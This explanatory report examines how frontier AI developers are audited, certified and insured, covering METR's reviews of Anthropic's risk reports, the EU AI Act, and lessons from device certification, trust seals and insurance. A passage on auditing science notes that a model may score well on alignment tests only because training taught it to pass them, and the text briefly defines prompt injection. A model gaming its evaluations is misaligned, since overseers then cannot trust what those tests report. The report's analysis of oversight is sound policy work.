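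In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reason becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

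The three reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

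An audit of paperwork can expose weak evidence even when the auditor agrees with the conclusion. METR (2026) essentially did such an audit in May, when it reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The report drew on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but it relied on evidence that had emerged later, including its own tests.

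When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

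Access then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. In November, after seeing extensive internal data, METR published a second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The October reviewers could criticise Anthropic's evidence but had little other evidence to weigh against it. The two reviews covered different risks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

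The public saw less of the evidence behind this deeper work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's. A second auditor with the same access could check METR's interpretation.

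In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science behind AI auditing is less developed than talk of auditing suggests. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

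Anthropic argues for confidentiality on the grounds that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. That would make the company more accountable but wouldn't help outside researchers improve the methods. Cotra's objection is most persuasive for misalignment, and much less so when the auditor is checking whether staff followed a release procedure, because the procedure provides a clear standard.

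### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to please it. This can badly distort the results, as it did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite further evidence from credit ratings. A study by Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

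An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company whose model it assesses. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic supplied most of the evidence and could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also soften its criticism, although the bluntness of the October review suggests that METR did not do so there.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor. But few organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If there were only three auditors, a developer would soon know them all, and a random draw might select one without the right expertise. Random assignment is better suited to simpler systems, such as hiring tools, because many firms could do the calculations.

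Pooled fees would be easier to arrange. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of the six companies in the September accord would cost about $6 million a year. Repeating one audit in five, the rate of the checks in Gujarat, would add about $1.2 million a year on average. A levy on the companies could cover the total even if the true cost were ten times as high.

Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture on some of its evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence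 in the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the company being evaluated, but only from AAL-3 upwards.

Governments can also oversee the auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a board in 2002 that decides who may audit public companies, investigates them and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. But Gujarat's regulator already had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, and New York's department already reviewed companies' compliance. In both places, somebody independent found the errors by repeating the work. An oversight body that only reads audit reports would probably miss the same kinds of errors.

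Illinois will be the first US state to require such audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers a few prominent companies, so officials should notice a missing audit more easily than in New York.

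A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions or protects its models from theft, but it suits the models themselves less well. METR assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change, and that any major release or serious incident lead to a new review.

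## What does a certificate prove?

Few hospitals or banks have time to study an audit report before they buy an AI system, and the developer may keep the report confidential. A certificate gives buyers a short statement they can use without seeing the evidence, so they depend on whoever wrote the standard and whoever checked compliance.

### From a standard to a certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish ISO/IEC 42001, which Agarwal and Nene (2025) describe in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* as the first management system standard for AI. ISO does not issue certificates. A company that wants one hires a certifier, usually a private firm, to compare its practices with the standard.

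An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, then checks whether the certifier is competent and impartial. It inspects the certifier's procedures and watches some of its audits, but it doesn't re-examine every company that passed. Accreditation is therefore better evidence of a certifier's general competence than of the reliability of any one certificate. The company still pays the certifier, as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors. For the most advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a new accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities.

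ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management system, which covers how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects faults. A lender could do all of this properly and still use a credit model that misjudges borrowers, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that ISO certification shows whether an organisation followed the right procedures, but not whether a particular system should run in a particular place. Certification still has some value, because a company that records and investigates its faults will probably fix more of them, and its procedures can outlast any one version of a model.

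Certifying a product requires a test and a pass mark. Agarwal and Nene list several standards for testing AI, including one for measuring how accurately a model classifies cases and another for assessing how well a neural network withstands disturbances. But a method for measuring accuracy doesn't specify how accurate a sepsis alarm needs to be. Somebody has to set the pass mark for each use, and a certificate for one use is poor evidence about another.

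### Who assesses high-risk AI in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. The assessment is supposed to show that the system meets legal requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In some cases a notified body, which is an outside certifier and often a private firm, carries it out. A national authority designates the certifier and, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the certifier falls short. In other cases the provider, usually the company that developed the system, does the assessment itself.

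| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and consumer credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

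According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online guide to the assessment rules, a public supervisory authority, rather than a notified body, carries out any outside assessment of biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The EU AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

The Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires a provider that assesses itself to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation, and check that it designed and developed the AI system as documented. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product complies with the law. A credit-scoring system could therefore carry a CE mark without any outsider having examined it. Self-assessment isn't pre-deployment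 review, because the developer needs nobody else's consent.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the dates in the table. It replaced the original dates of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were not ready. Notified bodies that already assess other products can assess the AI in them for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendments also confirm that adding AI doesn't oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body if the product's own law allows self-assessment. To keep that option, the manufacturer must apply standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

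If a company sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to release systems early and to describe later changes as minor.

Nobody can yet measure how well the AI Act's assessments work, because the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until late 2027. Older certification schemes offer some evidence about what to expect.

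### Medical devices certified in Europe first

Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell them in the EU. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, whereas in the United States the FDA decides whether a device can be sold. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

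| First approved in | Devices | Devices with a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After adjustment for time, type of treatment, regulatory pathway and company size, devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the hazard of an alert or recall (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

Every device in the study received a European certificate at some point, so the groups differ in whether the FDA had approved the device beforehand. They probably differ in other ways too. Of the 232 devices in the EU-first group, 103 had no US approval at all, and companies may have taken their riskiest or least-tested products to Europe because they expected an easier assessment there. If so, some of the difference is a selection effect, and stricter European certifiers might have kept some of those products off both markets without making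 any device safer. Hwang's team modelled devices approved only in the EU separately, but this can't fully account for companies' reasons for choosing Europe.

Another bias may lead the study to understate the difference. Recalls depend partly on use, and in an interview for TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, Hwang cited research suggesting that European doctors seldom use a device until its trial results appear.

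Not all devices in the American comparison group faced strict review either. Of the 206 devices approved in both the US and Europe, 40% reached the US market through the lighter 510(k) pathway. The median gap between the two approvals was one month for 510(k) devices and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval.

About 33 of the EU-first devices would have had an alert or recall, instead of 62, if their rate had matched that of the other devices. However, three years is a long time to wait for a good heart valve, and the study did not estimate how many patients benefited from earlier access. Hwang thought the EU did well to approve important devices quickly but did too little to distinguish them from the rest.

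Outsiders struggle to find out what evidence supports a European medical device certificate. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, wanted to compare the evidence behind European and US approvals, but could not find out what clinical data had been seen by the notified bodies, which issue the European certificates. They instead used assessments that Austria had made when deciding which treatments to pay for. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email that describes a notified body as working on behalf of the manufacturer and regarding clinical data as commercially sensitive. The EU has applied stricter rules to medical devices since 2021, so the 2014 paper describes an earlier system. If the test results behind an AI certificate were confidential,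 buyers would have similar difficulty finding out what evidence supported it.

### Trust seals on websites

Websites once displayed seals from private certifiers to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals from the two best-known schemes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, deserved more trust than other sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. The company's software gave each website a different email address and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the sites' programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman used the resulting ratings to assess about half a million popular sites.

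| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A seal is good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

**P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)**

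For TRUSTe, the figures were 0.17% and 0.38%. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The pattern held when Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of web address, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

The result doesn't show that certification made sites worse, because untrustworthy sites have more to gain from a seal and may have been keener to apply. In its reply, TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion of an earlier version of the study and said that every certified site had to make changes before it received a seal. The study and TRUSTe could both be right, since a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. A visitor deciding whether to trust a site needs to know how certified sites compare with the average. A regulator who wants to know whether certification improves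 behaviour would need to compare the same sites before and after it.

TRUSTe also certified something different from what SiteAdvisor measured. Its standards concerned privacy and informed choice, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Many visitors probably took the seal as a broader endorsement. Buyers could similarly mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for proof that a model is accurate.

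Weak checking made the selection problem worse. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and user complaints. According to Edelman, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change its practices as a result. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly and its sites did better, but the difference could be due to chance. Edelman found that three of its sites failed. At the average rate, about seven would have failed, and there would be about a 7% chance of seeing three or fewer. BBBOnLine's approach was also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog and later stopped accepting new applicants. AI certifiers that test each system carefully may also lack the capacity to meet demand.

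### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has a narrower aim. Since 2014 it has certified organisations that use five basic protections, such as firewalls and secure settings, against common internet attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* describes the basic level as a verified self-assessment. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical testing by an outside assessor.

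A UK minister said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a government speech for the Cyber Essentials scheme's tenth anniversary, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. An earlier official comparison found 80% fewer claims among certified organisations than among others with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

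Comparing organisations with the same policy removes differences in insurance cover, but they may still differ in other ways. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. Those that chose to apply may already have taken security more seriously than the rest.

An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 15% chance. If every certified organisation is careful and 80% of uncertified ones are careless, uncertified organisations have an average chance of 12.2%. Certified organisations would then be 92% less likely to claim even if the certificate had no effect. However, selection alone explains the gap here only if careless organisations are fifteen times as likely to claim as careful ones, which is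 a strong assumption. The five protections also block well-known attacks directly, so certification probably has some real benefit.

Making certification compulsory reduces this problem, because careless organisations can't opt out. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that security incidents fell by around 80% after the wealth management firm St James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner businesses. This is better evidence than a comparison with firms that chose not to apply, but other security improvements or a change in the number of attacks may have contributed to the fall.

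Cyber Essentials is a more promising model for AI than TRUSTe because an assessor can check whether a firewall is on, and a working firewall stops certain attacks. Some AI safeguards are similar, such as limits on who can change a model or a tested way to switch it off. Nobody has a comparable checklist that makes a medical diagnosis accurate or a targeting decision lawful.

### When the manufacturer does the certifier's work

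The US aviation regulator, the FAA, decides whether an aircraft type may fly, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to examine designs on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in this way in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a change to an existing system and said MCAS would operate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore gave it little attention. Boeing later made the software much more powerful but did not submit certification documents explaining the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector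 general that they did not.

An international panel convened by the FAA concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. In a 2016 Boeing survey described in the House transportation committee's 2020 final report, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training requirements.

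Delegation was only part of the failure. Some FAA staff knew about the change, but the information didn't reach the colleagues who needed it, which could also happen in an agency that did all its own checks. Most aircraft certified with the help of manufacturers' employees have flown safely. But the FAA relied partly on Boeing's description of what was new to decide which parts of the design to examine itself. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on the FAA's behalf.

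AI regulators will face the same difficulty with updates. If the developer decides whether an update is significant, it also decides whether anyone else will examine it.

### When should a certificate expire?

Certificates from notified bodies under the AI Act last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for other high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements. A developer that updates its model monthly would release 48 new versions during a four-year certificate.

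Certifiers could not repeat a full assessment for every version of a model. New EU rules for medical devices give notified bodies up to 120 days to audit a manufacturer's quality management system during initial certification (Mondaq, *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*). A developer could update its model four times in that period.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. This avoids needless reassessment, but small changes can add up. Suppose a provider classes an update as minor if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points. If every monthly update lowers it by 0.2 points, the model will have lost 9.6 points after four years without triggering a new assessment. Providers should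 therefore compare each version with the one the notified body certified, as well as the previous version.

A simple calculation suggests how long a certificate should last. If each update has an independent chance q of undoing something that the certifier verified, the probability that the certificate is still accurate after n updates is:

**(1 − q)ⁿ**

With q at 2%, that probability is 78% after a year of monthly updates and 38% after four years. A buyer who wants at least 90% confidence can rely on the certificate for only five updates. If automatic tests on every new version blocked 80% of the harmful changes, q would fall to 0.4% and the certificate could last for 26 updates. Certifiers don't know q in advance, but they could estimate it by fully reassessing a random sample of updates.

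Saparning proposes a digital certificate for one system in one setting. The certificate would have an expiry date, and the issuer could revoke it after an incident, drift or a change in the law. It would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence so that anyone could detect later tampering. To earn it, a system would have to reach a minimum score on each of five measures: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability.

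The fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the evidence, but not that the evidence was true or that the tests were any good. The scoring is also unfinished. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet approves systems whose scores are high enough, so the rule makes sense only if the scale is reversed. Nobody has a reliable way to reduce alignment to a number between 0 and 100 either.

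Websites use short-lived certificates to prove their identity to browsers. Industry rules cut the maximum lifetime of these certificates to 200 days in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 days in March 2029. Frequent renewal is practical because software can check within seconds that an applicant controls a web address. If a certificate expires, the browser warns visitors without waiting for an official to act. AI certificates could work this way for facts that software can check, such as which version is running or whether it passed a fixed set of tests. People need longer to judge whether doctors use a system safely, so those judgements need a separate certificate with a later expiry date.

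Automatic expiry would also change who has to act when evidence is missing. Regulators are often slow to withdraw a product, whereas a provider whose certificate is about to expire has to supply new evidence to keep operating. But a hospital that can no longer manage without the system will press for an extension, and officials may grant one without new evidence. They could instead allow a short extension for routine cases only, which would keep the hospital running and still give the provider a reason to finish the assessment.

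## Can insurers make AI safer?

An insurer has a reason to make an AI system safer because it has to pay if the system fails, whereas a certifier keeps its fee either way. But an insured customer has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, an effect known as moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the customer's reduced care causes.

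### How an insurer can reduce harm

Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways insurers act like regulators. Insurers set premiums according to risk, choose whom to cover, write conditions into policies, investigate claims, advise customers on preventing losses, fund research and work with public regulators.

Suppose a hospital wants cover for an AI system that reads scans. The insurer could lower the premium if radiologists regularly re-read a sample of the results. It could set a $500,000 deductible, so that the hospital pays for small errors itself and still has a reason to avoid them. It could require that a named person be able to switch the system off, send an engineer to check, and refuse to pay if the hospital broke that condition. It could also decline to cover the system at all.

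Safety research funded by insurers takes longer to reduce losses but can help everyone. US motor insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, condensed from an article by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue, argues that government regulators on average have no advantage in information and aren't paid for performance. Insurers are paid for performance, but they make money by reducing claims, which is different from reducing harm. For example, an insurer saves money if its customer's lawyers keep damaging evidence out of court.

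### A company that cannot pay

Insurance can help most when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, which is one of the cases where Shavell found liability too weak. Suppose an AI company has $100 million in assets and a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. A precaution costing $5 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. This would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, so the precaution is worth taking.

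But the company can't lose more than its $100 million, so the precaution saves it only 1% of that, or $1 million a year. With liability alone, it will not spend the $5 million.

The table shows how insurance changes the company's decision, assuming the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The saving includes any fall in the premium or in the company's own expected losses.

| Cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Company's yearly saving from the precaution |
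|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $1 million |
| $50 million, priced by risk | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $1 billion, priced by risk | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion, same price for everyone | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |

Insurance cover of $50 million changes little. After a disaster, the insurer would pay $50 million, the company would still lose everything, and victims would have $850 million in uncompensated losses. The coverage limit would have to reach $400 million before the precaution paid for itself.

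Full cover solves the problem only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. If the insurer can't tell, the company pays the same premium either way and has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

The company also wouldn't choose full cover, because it expects to lose $2 million a year without insurance, whereas the premium and the precaution together would cost it $15 million. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

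Some losses would be too large for any plausible insurance policy to cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would also bankrupt its developer.

### When does insurance reduce harm overall?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out conditions under which insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, but the company did not fund the research.

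The first condition is that companies would otherwise take too little care, for a reason that an insurer can correct. They may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, be racing for market share, or hope for a government rescue, and their founders may be overconfident about rare disasters. A developer may also neglect safety because its rivals would share the damage to the industry's reputation. Customers already punish a company whose products hurt them, so insurers can improve safety more when the victims are people who aren't its customers.

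The insurer must then work hard enough to outweigh the moral hazard. Trout expects this when an insurer has a few large customers, each worth the expense of inspecting, and when a single claim could cost it a great deal. Insurance insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of attention. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones, as do mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, compared with insurers owned by investors.

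Whether insurers make AI safer also depends on liability law. If a company pays only when a court finds it negligent, hiring lawyers may reduce claims more cheaply than preventing accidents. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless. Some immunities for military contractors remove liability altogether, which leaves an insurer with little to price.

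Studies of pollution broadly fit this account. Trout cites research in which insurance appeared to reduce large accidents, such as oil spills, but did little to reduce frequent minor pollution or made it worse. One of the studies, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), examined leaks from underground fuel tanks. Costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent after a state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners turned to private insurers, who charged according to risk.

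Trout's main model for AI is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US plant operators set up their own inspection body and a mutual insurer. The insurer covers only members of the inspection body and uses the inspection results when setting premiums. However, operators already had liability cover from a specialist insurer before the accident, and that hadn't prevented it. Federal regulators also kept the power to revoke a plant's licence, so the later safety record is evidence for insurance combined with a government veto, but provides little evidence about insurance alone.

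### A mandate for catastrophic risks

Trout proposes that governments require a few leading AI developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. Developers could not use a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent), because it would probably share its parent's optimism about the risks.

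No such cover is on sale. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout also estimates that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million, and would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint association if the developers didn't.

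A broader mandate might achieve less. Trout expects that if thousands of companies had to carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to learn about the other risks from claims.

Coverage limits are also a problem for the narrow mandate. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) consider an AI catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. A $2 billion policy would pay for 2% of that, an even smaller share than the $50 million policy covered in the example above. Trout thinks that, beyond some point, higher limits would hardly change how much effort anyone puts into safety. If so, most of the benefit would come from specialists who study these risks full-time and can demand changes.

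Those specialists would in effect be reviewers, because a developer couldn't legally operate without cover. With a mutual, the developers would own the reviewer. They would have a reason to police each other, since one company's disaster would cost them all, but they would also share an interest in keeping precautions cheap.

### The case from cyber insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose 2022 work Trout discusses, doubt that insurers often reduce harm below what it would have been without insurance. In their view, most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance creates. A deductible, for example, restores the customer's reason to be careful only by leaving part of the loss uninsured.

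They also point out that competition discourages insurers from paying for prevention. If an insurer spends $1 million making a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the following year. Trout accepts this argument and uses it to argue for having a single specialist insurer for frontier AI.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds the same weakness in more than two decades of cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers didn't know how often most attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers didn't foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

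Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but often not whether it did so properly. Insurers that tried more intrusive checks risked losing customers to rivals. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less.

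Insurers learned less than they should have even from past claims. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because the customer's opponents might use the record in court. The missing records made it harder to learn which safeguards work.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, and there is little agreement about which safeguards make AI systems safer. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and may be frequent enough for insurers to predict.

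Cyber insurance has had some success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. An insurer can insist on such a precaution even if it can't calculate how much the risk falls. But software companies were also promoting multi-factor authentication, so its spread doesn't show how many attacks insurers prevented.

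Insurers also can't simply reuse their cyber checklists. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's figure that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk. Trout suggests that insurers could instead require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads.

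### Drivers who let their insurer watch

Customers who meet an insurer's conditions may already have been careful, and the same selection effect makes the Cyber Essentials figures hard to interpret. A study of motor insurance separated this effect from changes in how carefully people behaved.

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2019) examined a programme at a large US insurer. New customers could plug a device into their car to track their driving for up to six months. The insurer told them it looked at mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking. Volunteers got a small discount immediately, and their driving determined a further discount or surcharge when they renewed. The average renewal discount was 7%.

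The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. Jin and Vasserman compared how many claims the same drivers made during and after monitoring. To remove other trends, they subtracted the change over the same periods among drivers who never joined the monitoring programme.

Drivers made 23% fewer claims while the insurer monitored them than they did afterwards. The monitoring device was active for an average of 142 days, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months would have reduced claims by about 30%. They found no similar difference between drivers who had been monitored and those who had not in later periods, when the insurer was monitoring nobody, which makes it more likely that monitoring caused the reduction.

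In the first period, safer driving under monitoring explained 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring.

This is good evidence that an insurer can change behaviour, but the same drivers had more claims once the device was gone. An AI insurer that inspected a company once a year might therefore see only its best behaviour. Only about 10 to 20% of customers completed the programme, and the effect could be smaller on drivers reluctant to be monitored. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have paid $93 to avoid monitoring. A company would probably object more strongly to showing an insurer its AI logs, which may contain trade secrets and customers' data.

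The insurer also had enough accidents to learn which driving habits were dangerous, since a million drivers each made a liability claim about once every ten years. A bank's insurer could perhaps learn in the same way from the everyday errors of a customer-service chatbot. Catastrophes at a handful of frontier developers would be too rare for any insurer to do this.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

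Most insurers have responded to AI by trying to avoid insuring it. Many existing business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from it that the insurer never priced. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. The exclusion for general business liability became available on 1 January 2026.

CSIS reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April, the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no current plans to use it.

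Some AI exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and wanted a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

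A small specialist market is growing alongside the exclusions.

| Provider | What it offers or does |
|---|---|
| CFC | Explicit AI cover across seven types of policy since June 2026 |
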